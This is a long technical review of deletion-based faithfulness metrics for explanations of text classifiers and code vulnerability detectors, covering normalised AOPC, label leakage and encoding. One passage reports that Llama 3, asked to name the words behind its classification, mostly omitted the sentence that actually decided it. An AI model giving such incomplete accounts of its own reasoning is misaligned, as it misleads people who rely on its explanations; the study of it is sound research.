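| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search took 4.37 seconds, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. With a beam size of one, it took 0.38 seconds and still reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717. The search also did better than LIME on a measure it had not optimised, changing the classifier's decision after removing an average of 25.2% of the words, compared with 28.1%.

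That second result is only partly independent, because both measures give better scores to deletions that lower the same probability. Adding more metrics of this kind may not help much. *DeepFaith* (2025) uses ten faithfulness metrics, and its formulas for the effect of an edit include the drop in the prediction, the prediction after the edit, and the ratio of that prediction to the original. For a single text, all three rank any set of edits in the same order.

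If the size of the selected set can vary, a search for the largest drop isn't penalised for including irrelevant tokens. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two explanations of the same image that both have a deletion score of 0.118, although one highlights far more than necessary. The paper's own metric, which subtracts a penalty for size, gives them scores of 0.617 and −0.019. For text with redundant evidence, such a penalty could wrongly favour an explanation that selects only "superb", since that word is enough to support the prediction.

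### Circularity and the case for optimising

Ju, Zhang and colleagues object in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) that a deletion test is itself an explainer. A test that deletes one token and records the drop does exactly what occlusion does. They conclude that the test measures how closely another explainer agrees with the test, not how faithful that explainer is.

To show the problem, they compared three explainers on one BERT sentiment classifier. Leave-one-out is occlusion by deletion, and input marginalisation is occlusion with replacement words from BERT. HEDGE splits a text into smaller and smaller spans and scores each span by replacing everything else with PAD symbols. They scored all three explainers with different versions of AOPC, and a higher score counts as better in every column.

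| Explainer | Deleting top words | Replacing top words with samples from BERT | Padding low-ranked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Input marginalisation | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each explainer wins the test that most resembles its own procedure. Input marginalisation leads by only 0.013 here, but by more when Ju and colleagues measure the area under the curve of remaining probabilities. HEDGE's win is harder to interpret because the padding test changes the low-ranked words instead of the top-ranked ones, so it measures something different as well as using a different symbol.

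*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) repeats the circularity argument and cites another benchmark's warning that the similarity between LIME's method and the deletion test may skew LIME's results. LIME removes tokens to compute its scores, and it often wins deletion tests, including those in ERASER and in the counter-speech study.

However, an explainer that resembles the test does not always win it. In Zhou and Shah's test, which deletes words, occlusion also deletes words but scored below integrated gradients, which deletes nothing. Removing several tokens together can affect a classifier differently from removing one, for example when the words are redundant. Ju and colleagues therefore go too far in treating the score as mere agreement between explainers, but their results show that a narrow win may reflect the choice of removal operation.

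Zhou and Shah use the circularity to defend optimising a metric. They argue that every metric defines an explainer, the one that finds the best-scoring explanation, so optimising the metric is legitimate if it captures what people want. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, agree that optimising a benchmark is not cheating in itself. Researchers made real progress in image recognition by working to reduce the error rate on ImageNet. But a useful benchmark, they add, must reward only changes that bring the desired improvement, and they think these metrics don't.

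The disagreement depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who wants to know which two deletions would most reduce the probability should use the search, because it answers that directly. But it may give a wrong answer about which words led the classifier to call "The film is not bad." positive. In the more realistic version of that example, the search for the best two-word deletion selects "not" and a neutral word, because leaving "bad" in place keeps the probability at 0.1.

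### How the search resembles an adversarial attack

An adversarial attack looks for a small change to an input that makes a classifier give a very different answer. A search for the deletions that most change the classifier's answer does the same, but can only remove words. An explainer that uses this search may therefore present a weakness of the classifier as an explanation.

This is a serious concern because there are so many possible deletions. A 19-word sentence has 11,628 sets of five words. If deleting one in a thousand of these sets left a fragment that caused a large accidental drop, there would be about twelve such sets. A random choice would almost never hit one, but an effective search is likely to. The explainer's score would then rise even if the chosen words had no influence on the prediction for the intact sentence.

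Zhou and Shah considered a related danger, that a word might have a large effect in one fragment but not in most others. LIME and SHAP reduce this risk by averaging over many fragments. To test whether beam search relied on such cases, Zhou and Shah added random noise to each explainer's ranking and rescored it. Comprehensiveness fell slightly faster for beam search than for the other explainers, but beam search stayed ahead even when the noise had a standard deviation of four ranks. They infer that beam search exploited the classifier only slightly, if at all.

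This is reasonable evidence that the high scores do not depend on one exact order of deletion. It is weaker evidence about ordinary sentences, because the noisy rankings still produce fragments with words deleted. A stricter check would be to search with one removal operation and score the result with another, so that a quirk in how the classifier handles deletion would be less likely to affect both the search and the score.

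Hsia and colleagues raised the score by changing the classifier and leaving the explanations alone. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was an intact text, the explanation alone, or the text without the explanation. The original classifier handled intact texts. For a text without its explanation, the program set the probability of the predicted class to zero. If the original classifier gave that class a probability of 0.7 for the full text and 0.4 after the removal, the drop rose from 0.3 to 0.7.

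On film reviews, this trick raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing any prediction or explanation for the intact texts. Random explanations rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored with the unmodified classifier. One can object that the modified program is a different model, and that it really responds strongly to the removals. The experiment is therefore a warning mainly for benchmarks in which participants supply the classifier, and matters less when a researcher compares explainers on one classifier that nobody has altered for the test.

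### Selections that reveal the label

An explanation can also make a prediction look better supported than it is. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, describe a hospital note that says a patient "denies chest pain". Given the full note, the probability that the patient will return to hospital might be 55%. An explainer that looks for evidence of a return may leave out "denies", and the probability might then appear to be 80%. They call this label leakage when the explainer uses the true label, but the same distortion can occur with the predicted label.

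LIME and SHAP can have this problem because they compute scores for one class at a time, so words that support another class fall to the bottom of a signed ranking. Leaving those words out even improves the sufficiency score. In the hospital example, the score is 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25, which is better than the zero an explanation would get for preserving the prediction exactly. Jethani and colleagues propose explainers designed to select words that keep the probabilities of all classes close to their original values.

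In more extreme cases, the choice of tokens reveals the label even though the tokens themselves carry little information about it. Hsia and colleagues imagine an explainer that selects a full stop for every positive text and a comma for every negative one. A classifier trained only on these selections can learn to predict the label perfectly. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) shows that explainers trained to select inputs can encode predictions in this way. On images of handwritten digits, selecting a single black background pixel was enough to predict the label more than 90% of the time.

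An ordinary deletion test catches the punctuation code if the classifier was trained on full texts and ignores punctuation, because removing the mark then barely changes the probability. The test works less well when one input determines which other input matters. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example with three random yes-or-no features, a, b and c. 90% of the time, the label matches a if c is "yes" and b if c is "no". The explainer selects a in the first case and b in the second, but never c.

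Suppose the explainer selects a, and a is "yes". Someone who knows only that value should give the label "yes" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.7. Someone who also knows how the explainer chooses can infer that c is "yes" and raise the probability to 0.9. Puli and colleagues define encoding as cases like this, where the explainer's choice of inputs adds information about the label beyond the values of those inputs.

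The deletion score favours this explainer. Suppose an ideal classifier always gives the correct probability for whatever features remain. When c is "yes", removing feature a lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, and no other single removal causes a larger average drop. Letting the explainer select two features does not fix this. Removing a and the deciding feature c gives an average drop of 0.4, but so does removing a and b, although b is irrelevant when c is "yes". Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR, which trains a new model after the removal, also gives the encoding explainer its best possible score.

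They found the same pattern in explanations by the language model Llama 3. Each review had the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "that is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model to classify each review and select every word it had based the classification on. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective applied. A reader would wrongly conclude that only the adjective mattered. The reviews follow a fixed template, so the rate may be different for natural text.

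EVAL-X tests for encoding by training a separate model on randomly masked texts and checking how well it predicts the label from the selected tokens alone. Hsia and colleagues passed this test by selecting the words that occur disproportionately often with the predicted label in the training data, using no information about how the classifier worked beyond its prediction. With ten words per film review, EVAL-X's model was right 83.7% of the time, against 92.5% for the original classifier on full texts. They counted only a gap of more than ten points as detection, so this 8.8-point gap did not qualify.

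Puli and colleagues' alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score for the information that the choice of tokens adds. With a large enough penalty, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. This guarantee assumes exact probabilities, but in practice researchers estimate them with trained models, and an estimation error can penalise a non-encoding explanation or fail to penalise an encoding one.

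## Why scores from different models and datasets cannot be compared directly

Researchers also use deletion scores to compare classifiers. They apply one explainer to two classifiers and conclude that the classifier with the higher score is easier to explain, or that a new training method has made explanations more faithful. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compare models this way, including Hase and colleagues' comparison of classifiers trained with and without gaps. Such conclusions are unsafe because the classifier and the input limit how high or low the score can go, regardless of the explainer, and these limits vary widely.

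### Perfect explanations with unequal scores

Edin and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two models simple enough to explain perfectly. Each takes four features that are either present or absent and adds up the weights of those present. When all four are present, both models output 1, and the weights are the correct explanation. The table shows the total drop in output after each feature is removed, from the largest weight to the smallest. Comprehensiveness is the average of these four drops.

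| Model | Weights | Drop after 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Concentrated | 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |

For sufficiency, Edin and colleagues remove the smallest weights first, which gives 0.50 for the spread model and 0.35 for the concentrated one. Lower is better, so the concentrated model again scores better. Neither explanation contains an error, and the scores differ because the concentrated model relies mainly on one feature. Edin and colleagues accept that this may be a good property, but they think researchers should measure it separately.

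A flawed explanation of one model can score higher than a perfect explanation of another. If an explainer swaps the top two features of the concentrated model, the drops are 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and comprehensiveness is 0.775, compared with 0.75 for the perfect explanation of the spread model.

Features that act together widen the differences. Edin and colleagues' OR model outputs 0.7 if at least one of the first two features is present, plus 0.3 if at least one of the last two is. Their AND model uses the same weights but adds each one only if both features in the pair are present. No ranking can get a comprehensiveness score above 0.60 on the OR model, because removing the first feature never changes the output. On the AND model, the best ranking scores 0.925 and the worst 0.65, so even the worst scores higher than the best ranking on the OR model.

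Subtracting a random baseline does not make the scores comparable. A random order has an expected comprehensiveness of 0.625 on both linear models, but the perfect explanation scores 0.125 higher than this on the spread model and 0.275 higher on the concentrated one.

### Rescaling between the limits

Edin and colleagues' solution is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking can reach for a given model and input, and to place the explainer's score between them:

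`normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)`

The worst ranking then scores 0 and the best scores 1. Both perfect explanations of the linear models score 1, and the flawed explanation of the concentrated model scores (0.775 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35), or about 0.77. The equation printed in the paper mistakenly subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give the best ranking 0 and the worst −1. The paper's algorithm correctly subtracts the lower limit.

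Dividing by the drop for an empty input, as Zhao and Aletras do, would not change the scores here, because the outputs of all four toy models fall from 1 to 0 when every feature is removed.

Edin and colleagues find the exact limits by trying every possible order of removal. A 12-token text has 479 million orders, but they involve only 4,096 different masked texts because the classifier's output depends only on which tokens are missing. That number doubles with each additional token, so an exact search is practical only for short texts.

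For longer texts they use beam search, as Zhou and Shah did, running it once to find the highest score and once to find the lowest. They estimate that this takes B × N² runs of the classifier, where B is the beam size and N is the number of tokens, compared with N runs for ordinary AOPC. With a beam size of 5, a 100-token text needs about 50,000 runs. This took around a minute with BERT on a data-centre graphics processor, and a 512-token text took about ten minutes. The limits do not depend on the explainer, so researchers can reuse them for every explainer they test on the same model and data.

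Beam search can miss the best ranking. The estimated upper limit is then too low, and an explainer seems closer to perfect than it is. Edin and colleagues guard against this by doubling the beam size until two doublings in a row barely change the limits.

### What normalisation changes on real classifiers

Edin and colleagues tested twelve publicly available classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT). They used eight explainers and five datasets: three of reviews (Yelp, IMDB and SST-2), one of news items sorted by topic (AG-News) and one of sentence pairs (SNLI).

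On 339 Yelp reviews short enough for an exact search, the upper limit on AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT classifier. The classifiers differ in training data as well as architecture, so the gap does not establish that RoBERTa generally has lower limits.

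To see how much normalisation matters, they ranked the models and the explainers before and after normalising AOPC, and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order). The table gives the results for the longer texts.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Explainers, comprehensiveness | Explainers, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
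| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually reorders the models more than the explainers. On AG-News, the correlation between the model rankings before and after normalisation is 0.25, which means that about three in eight pairs of models swap places. But the pattern is less uniform than Edin and colleagues suggest. On SNLI, normalisation left the models in the same order for sufficiency but changed the order of some explainers.

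Normalising can change the ranking of explainers, even though the limits for any one text are the same for all of them, because it changes how much each text counts in the average. Suppose the limits are 0.1 and 0.2 for one text and 0.2 and 0.8 for another. Explainer P scores 0.20 and 0.50, and explainer Q scores 0.10 and 0.65. Q has the higher raw average, 0.375 against 0.35. After normalisation, P scores 1 and 0.5 and Q scores 0 and 0.75, so P has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.375.

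A beam size of 5 was enough for every dataset except AG-News, which needed 1,000. With a beam of 1,000, a typical 37-word news item takes about 1.4 million runs, slightly more than a 512-token text takes with a beam of 5. Edin and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the prediction for these items changes only when several words are deleted together, and that a small beam misses the right combinations.

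Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best explainer, DecompX, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa, both trained on IMDB. The paper suggests that RoBERTa fits the explainers' simplifying assumptions less well. Alternatively, beam search may have found deletions that exploit RoBERTa's odd responses to masked text, in which case the upper limit would include an effect that a faithful explanation need not reproduce. Normalised AOPC measures how close a ranking comes to the best order of deletion, so it still has the other weaknesses of deletion tests.

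### When a low score reflects good behaviour

Crothers and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets, using integrated gradients for both. To calculate "fidelity", they mask the highest-ranked tokens until the predicted label changes, then subtract the average percentage masked from 100, instead of measuring a drop in probability. A text whose label never changes contributes zero. F1, in the table below, measures accuracy by balancing missed cases against false alarms.

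| Dataset | F1, BERT / RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT / RoBERTa | Label never changed, BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35% / 35.5% |
| Wikipedia toxic comments | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9% / 86% |
| Civil comments | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88% / 94% |
| Climate tweets | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5% / 14% |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers are almost equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. BERT scores higher because masking changed its label on far more comments, although each change took more masking on average. RoBERTa's average of 11.8 comes entirely from the 14% of comments whose label changed. Those comments must average about 84, which means that masking roughly 16% of their tokens was enough to change the label. BERT changed its label on 91% of comments, and the same calculation gives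 them an average of about 33, which means masking about two-thirds of their tokens.

About 91% of the comments in this collection are inoffensive. If the sample has a similar mix, most of BERT's label changes were from "inoffensive" to "toxic". Deleting words from a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic, so BERT probably got its higher score by making mistakes on mostly masked text. Crothers and colleagues argue that RoBERTa's low score here may reflect useful resilience to attacks that remove words.

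A news item about a recall vote in Venezuela illustrates how the deletion test resembles an adversarial attack. A BERT classifier correctly labeled the item world news, but switched to business news when an attack replaced "vote" with "election". Masking "vote" had the same effect. The deletion test would give a higher score both because the explainer found this word and because the classifier is so easily misled.

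This argument depends on the task. Deleting the praise from a positive review removes the reason for its label, so a good sentiment classifier should sometimes change its answer. A constant answer can also mean that the classifier ignores its input. RoBERTa's F1 rules out this possibility for the Wikipedia comments, but fidelity alone could not.

An earlier study reported that adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the training data, makes models more faithful to their explanations. Crothers and colleagues trained 32 classifiers this way and found no consistent effect. On ordinary film reviews, BERT's fidelity was 49.1 before adversarial training and between 45.4 and 49.9 after training on four kinds of attack. On civil comments, RoBERTa's rose from 5.0 to between 60.3 and 86.9. Crothers and colleagues propose calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking" and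 advise against using it to decide which model is more interpretable.

### Text from another domain

A score can also rise when the same classifier is tested on unfamiliar text. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT on one kind of review and tested it on others. They expected explanations to become less faithful, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency often improved. The table gives comprehensiveness for a classifier trained on Yelp. The scores are averages over several amounts of masking, already divided by the drop for an empty input.

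| Test data | F1 | DeepLift | Random | DeepLift's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| SST-2 | 86.8 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| IMDB | 88.6 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

DeepLift's score rises by up to 0.07 on the unfamiliar reviews, but the random score rises by the same amount, so DeepLift's lead does not grow. Both scores may rise because the classifier is less certain about unfamiliar text, so removing almost any token shifts the probability more. Chrysostomou and Aletras did not test this explanation.

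Not every increase disappears in this way. Scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, scored 0.08 above random selection on Yelp and 0.15 above it on IMDB. Other explainers fell to or below the random baseline. With a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of pantry products, random selection scored 0.27, DeepLift 0.25 and plain attention 0.22.

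Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an explainer on unfamiliar text only if it beats random selection, and they add that a larger lead means a more faithful explanation. Comparing leads is reasonable for explainers tested on the same model and data, but the linear models above show that the largest possible lead can differ between models.

### Random starting points and confidence

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) measured the percentage of tokens they had to replace with UNK before the prediction changed. When Kernel SHAP ranked the tokens in film reviews, this was 10% for BERT and 19% for RoBERTa, although both models classified at least 92% of the reviews correctly. Kernel SHAP may work less well on RoBERTa, or RoBERTa's predictions may depend on more of the words.

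They also trained each classifier twice, changing only the random starting values of the layers added on top of the pretrained network. The two versions gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the texts, depending on the dataset and model, but their explanations often differed. For a positive film review that begins "at heart the movie is a deftly wrought suspense yarn", plain gradients selected six top tokens for each version, and only "at" and "yarn" appeared in both sets.

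Zafar and colleagues call the two versions almost functionally equivalent and treat the difference between their explanations as a failure of the explainers. However, classifiers can agree on labels while relying on different words, in which case two different explanations can both be faithful. Crothers and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that identical models with different starting points get very different deletion scores. The reported results do not show this, because Zafar and colleagues give only the overlap in top tokens for the second version, not its deletion score.

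Zafar and colleagues also report scores for untrained classifiers, whose added layers still had random values. With Kernel SHAP on film reviews, an untrained BERT classifier changed its label after 9% of the tokens were deleted, slightly sooner than the trained one, although the untrained classifier's accuracy was only 27%. Explainers beat random selection on such models, which Zafar and colleagues find worrying. But a faithful explainer should do so, because even an untrained network responds to some tokens more than others. The result is a good reason not to treat a high score as evidence that a model has learned anything sensible.

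At the opposite extreme, an untrained RoBERTa classifier apparently gave every film review the same label, and every explainer had to replace 99% or 100% of the tokens. No explanation can score well on a classifier whose label never changes. If the probability doesn't change either, both limits are zero and normalised AOPC is undefined.

Because of saturation, confidence alone can also change the score. Suppose two classifiers always make the same decisions, but the less confident one always has half the logit gap of the other. If deleting the same top tokens takes the more confident classifier's gap from 2 to −1, its probability falls more, by 0.612 against 0.354. If the deletion takes that gap from 6 to 3 instead, the less confident classifier's probability falls more, by 0.135 against 0.045. Which classifier looks more faithful therefore depends on how confident both were before the deletion.

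### Pruned language models

Researchers still compare models by their raw scores. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, from June 2026, tests whether shrinking a language model by removing attention layers makes its explanations less faithful. Its four authors, two of whom also worked on normalised AOPC, removed up to 16 attention layers from five models and scored LIME and Kernel SHAP on 200 texts from each of eight datasets. They concluded that pruning often makes explanations less faithful even when the models remain accurate.

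The tables report unnormalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency, without a random baseline. The LIME results below show why this is a problem. Tweets in TweetEval have three possible labels, while answers in BoolQ can be only yes or no.

| Model and dataset | Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, BoolQ | 0 | 0.836 | 0.344 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | 16 | 0.501 | −0.003 |
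| Llama-3, TweetEval | 0 | 0.520 | 0.016 |
| Llama-3, TweetEval | 16 | 0.350 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3, BoolQ | 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 |
| Llama-3, BoolQ | 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3, BoolQ | 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 |

After heavy pruning, both Mistral on BoolQ and Llama-3 on TweetEval are close to guessing. Comprehensiveness disappears for Mistral but rises to 17 times its unpruned value for Llama-3. It is more likely that pruning changed how far the probabilities can move than that it ruined Mistral's explanations and greatly improved Llama-3's.

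On BoolQ, removing one layer from Llama-3 cuts comprehensiveness by three-quarters, and removing three more restores most of it, while accuracy stays within 0.002. LIME may have failed on the version with one layer removed, or that version may have responded differently to missing tokens. A random baseline would help distinguish these explanations, because a general change in how the model responds to missing tokens should also affect the random score.

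*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* acknowledges that a decline in the models' average confidence could partly explain the lower scores. It also reports that the overlap between the highlighted words and the words people marked changed much less than the faithfulness scores did. It interprets this as explanations staying plausible while becoming less faithful. The same pattern could also arise if the explanations stayed about as faithful and the pruned models gave less extreme probabilities.

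### Comparisons that remain sound

It is safest to compare explainers on the same classifier, with the same texts, removal operation and numbers of tokens removed, because the same limits then apply to all their scores. Edin and colleagues consider normalisation unnecessary for such comparisons, but acknowledge that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

Sun's thesis follows this approach by fixing the amount masked for each dataset, at one to five tokens in short texts and 1% to 5% of the tokens in long ones. The resulting scores can be used to rank explainers within each dataset, but not to compare short texts with long ones. Sun also measures the drop in log probability, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.45 counts the same as one from 0.02 to 0.01. These scores have no fixed maximum and cannot be compared with ordinary comprehensiveness scores.

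To compare texts of different lengths, a test must at least use the same number of removal steps for each text. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that combine several kinds of document input, does this by removing an equal percentage of the features at each step. This makes the averages easier to compare, but the highest and lowest attainable scores can still differ between documents.

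A random baseline for each model is enough to test whether an explainer works better than chance on that model. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides every score by its random baseline, so a value above 1 means better than chance. The size of the ratio is harder to interpret, because perfect explanations would get different ratios for the two linear models, 1.2 and 1.44.

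Anyone claiming that an explainer works better on one model than on another needs to know the limits of the score on both models, even if the models are equally accurate. Hsia and colleagues modified a classifier in a way that raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.13 to 0.61 on questions about medical trials, with no change in F1.

Finding the limits may take too much computation for large language models. The pruning experiments already took more than 6,000 hours of GPU time, and a beam search would multiply the number of runs for every text and every pruned version. Scoring random rankings would add far less computation because they need no explainer, and it would at least show when a pruned model had become more or less sensitive to missing tokens in general.

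## Code vulnerability detectors: high fidelity without finding the flaw

In the file-transfer program curl, a small arithmetic mistake in a function that prints warnings caused a security flaw (CVE-2018-16842). The repair changed `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1`. Reveal, a detector that processes code as a graph, correctly flagged the function, but Cheng and colleagues found that none of five explainers highlighted the faulty line. These explanations don't show a developer what to repair, but they could still be faithful, because Reveal may not have relied on that line. Even a well-controlled deletion test measures at best what the detector relied on, so it cannot show whether an explanation locates the flaw.

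### Coverage of triggering and fixing lines

Cheng and colleagues scored the same explanations for fidelity and for how well they located the flaw. They tested three sequence-based detectors, which use recurrent networks that process code one token at a time. TokenLSTM takes a whole function as input. VulDeePecker takes slices around risky library calls, and SySeVR covers more kinds of risky statement and follows control flow as well as data flow. They explained these detectors' predictions with LIME, SHAP, gradient times input, LRP and DeepLift. They also tested four graph-based detectors (Reveal, Devign, IVDetect and DeepWuKong) with five explainers for graph networks.

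The researchers took code from two collections. The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD) contains test programs with labelled flaws, and they used six common types of flaw, such as out-of-bounds writes and integer overflows. The Fan dataset, also known as BigVul, contains more than 10,000 vulnerable functions from real projects, with their repaired versions. Most detectors had an F1 above 90% on SARD but did far worse on the Fan dataset. The researchers calculated deletion fidelity at k = 1, 3, 5 and 7 for the vulnerable code that each detector had correctly flagged.

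To measure location, they labelled two kinds of line. Triggering lines are where the flaw takes effect, and fixing lines are those that the repair changes. Here is one of their SARD examples in simplified form:

```cpp
char *data = new char[50];          // fixing line
memset(data, 'A', 49);              // fixing line
data[49] = '\0';                    // fixing line
char dest[100];
memset(dest, 'C', 99);
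dest[99] = '\0';
memmove(dest, data, strlen(dest));  // triggering line
dest[99] = '\0';
```

The `memmove` call copies 99 characters from a buffer that holds only 50. The standard repair enlarges this buffer to 100 characters, which changes the three fixing lines and leaves the triggering line unchanged.

Line coverage is the share of tokens in the labelled lines that also appear in the top-k set. If the fixing lines contain 20 tokens, including four of the top seven, coverage is 4/20, or 0.20. The score is low even though most of the top seven tokens are in the right lines, and if all seven were, it would still be only 7/20, or 0.35. Cheng and colleagues therefore report the best possible coverage alongside the actual coverage.

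### Fidelity and coverage compared

For SySeVR at k = 7, LIME's deletion fidelity was 0.86 on SARD and 0.22 on the Fan dataset, compared with 0.13 and 0.01 for random tokens. Cheng and colleagues take such fluctuations as a sign that fidelity alone cannot establish how good an explainer is. But without normalisation, the gap between datasets does not show that LIME worked worse on the Fan dataset, and LIME clearly beat random selection on both.

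For SySeVR on the Fan dataset, LIME's top seven tokens covered 3% of the tokens in the fixing lines, the same as random selection. The maximum possible was 28%. The table gives deletion fidelity and fixing-line coverage on SARD, also at k = 7.

| Explainer | TokenLSTM, fidelity / coverage | SySeVR, fidelity / coverage | VulDeePecker, fidelity / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.65 / 0.17 | 0.86 / 0.21 | 0.65 / 0.23 |
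| LRP | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.69 / 0.18 | 0.64 / 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.66 / 0.17 | 0.65 / 0.19 | 0.62 / 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.57 / 0.23 | 0.64 / 0.24 | 0.55 / 0.28 |
| DeepLift | 0.38 / 0.22 | 0.42 / 0.25 | 0.46 / 0.11 |
| Random | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 0.15 | 0.12 / 0.18 |
| Best possible coverage | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

SHAP and DeepLift have the lowest fidelity of the five explainers for TokenLSTM and SySeVR, but the highest coverage of fixing-line tokens. For VulDeePecker, DeepLift has the lowest fidelity and the lowest coverage, which is below that of random selection. All five explainers have at least three times the fidelity of random selection for every detector, but less than twice its coverage for SySeVR and VulDeePecker.

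Coverage of triggering lines was also poor. For SySeVR, LIME covered nearly twice as much as random selection, but less than half of what was possible. Four of the five graph explainers usually did worse than random, which suggests that they systematically highlighted other code. One reason, according to Cheng and colleagues, is that triggering lines occur in both vulnerable and repaired code, so a detector that learns to separate the two may give them little weight. In the example, the `memmove` call is identical in both versions. To identify the flaw, a detector would still need this call, because a 50-character buffer is dangerous only if something reads past its end.

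### Edits that flip the label without touching the flaw

Cheng and colleagues tested whether irrelevant code can change a detector's prediction by making 100 random edits to each correctly flagged piece of code, changing one to three tokens or graph nodes at a time. Among the edits that flipped the label to "safe", the share that touched neither a triggering nor a fixing line was 0.43 for VulDeePecker, 0.66 for SySeVR, 0.78 for TokenLSTM and 0.90 for IVDetect. They infer that an explanation can have high fidelity without containing anything relevant to the vulnerability.

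The inference is sound, but the share is a poor measure of how much a detector relies on irrelevant code, because most code in a function is irrelevant. Suppose 10 of a function's 100 tokens are in relevant lines, and a researcher edits each token once. If editing a relevant token flips the label half the time and editing any other token flips it 5% of the time, relevant tokens will account for 5 flips on average and irrelevant tokens for 4.5. The share of flips from irrelevant tokens is then 0.47, even though editing a relevant token is ten times as likely to flip the label.

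The share also depends heavily on the choice of functions. On the smaller set of SARD functions that the researchers used for their next experiment, it was 0.26 instead of 0.90 for the same IVDetect model, and 0.37 instead of 0.78 for TokenLSTM.

Random edits probably seldom flipped the sequence-based detectors' labels. On SARD, altering three random tokens lowered their probabilities by only 0.04 or 0.05 on average. If a detector starts out almost certain, flipping its label takes a drop of about 0.5, so at most about one in ten of these edits could have flipped it. An explainer that searches for influential tokens can still find edits that flip the label, but some of these may work only because they break the code's syntax.

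### Retraining on matched pairs

Vulnerable and safe functions in a dataset can differ in ways unrelated to the flaw, and a detector can learn those differences instead. Cheng and colleagues tried to remove these differences by pairing each vulnerable SARD function with its repaired version and keeping only pairs with the same number of lines. They retrained four detectors on these pairs, leaving out detectors that use slices, whose placeholder names can add new differences between the two versions.

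They then compared explanations for two types of flaw on which the original and retrained detectors performed about equally well. TokenLSTM's accuracy was 0.90 on one type and 0.97 on the other, both before and after retraining. The table shows the results for its explainers at k = 7.

| Explainer | Fidelity, before | Fidelity, after | Fixing-line coverage, before | Fixing-line coverage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
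| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| LRP | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| DeepLift | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Coverage rose for every explainer except DeepLift, while fidelity fell for all five. Cheng and colleagues call the fall "paradoxical" and count it as evidence against the metric. But the fidelity scores come from two different models and are not normalised, so the highest attainable drop may have changed. The results for the retrained detector also include no random baseline. Redundancy could also lower the score. In the SARD example, the size of the small buffer appears in all three fixing lines, so a detector that has learned to use it can still find it after the test removes some of the tokens.

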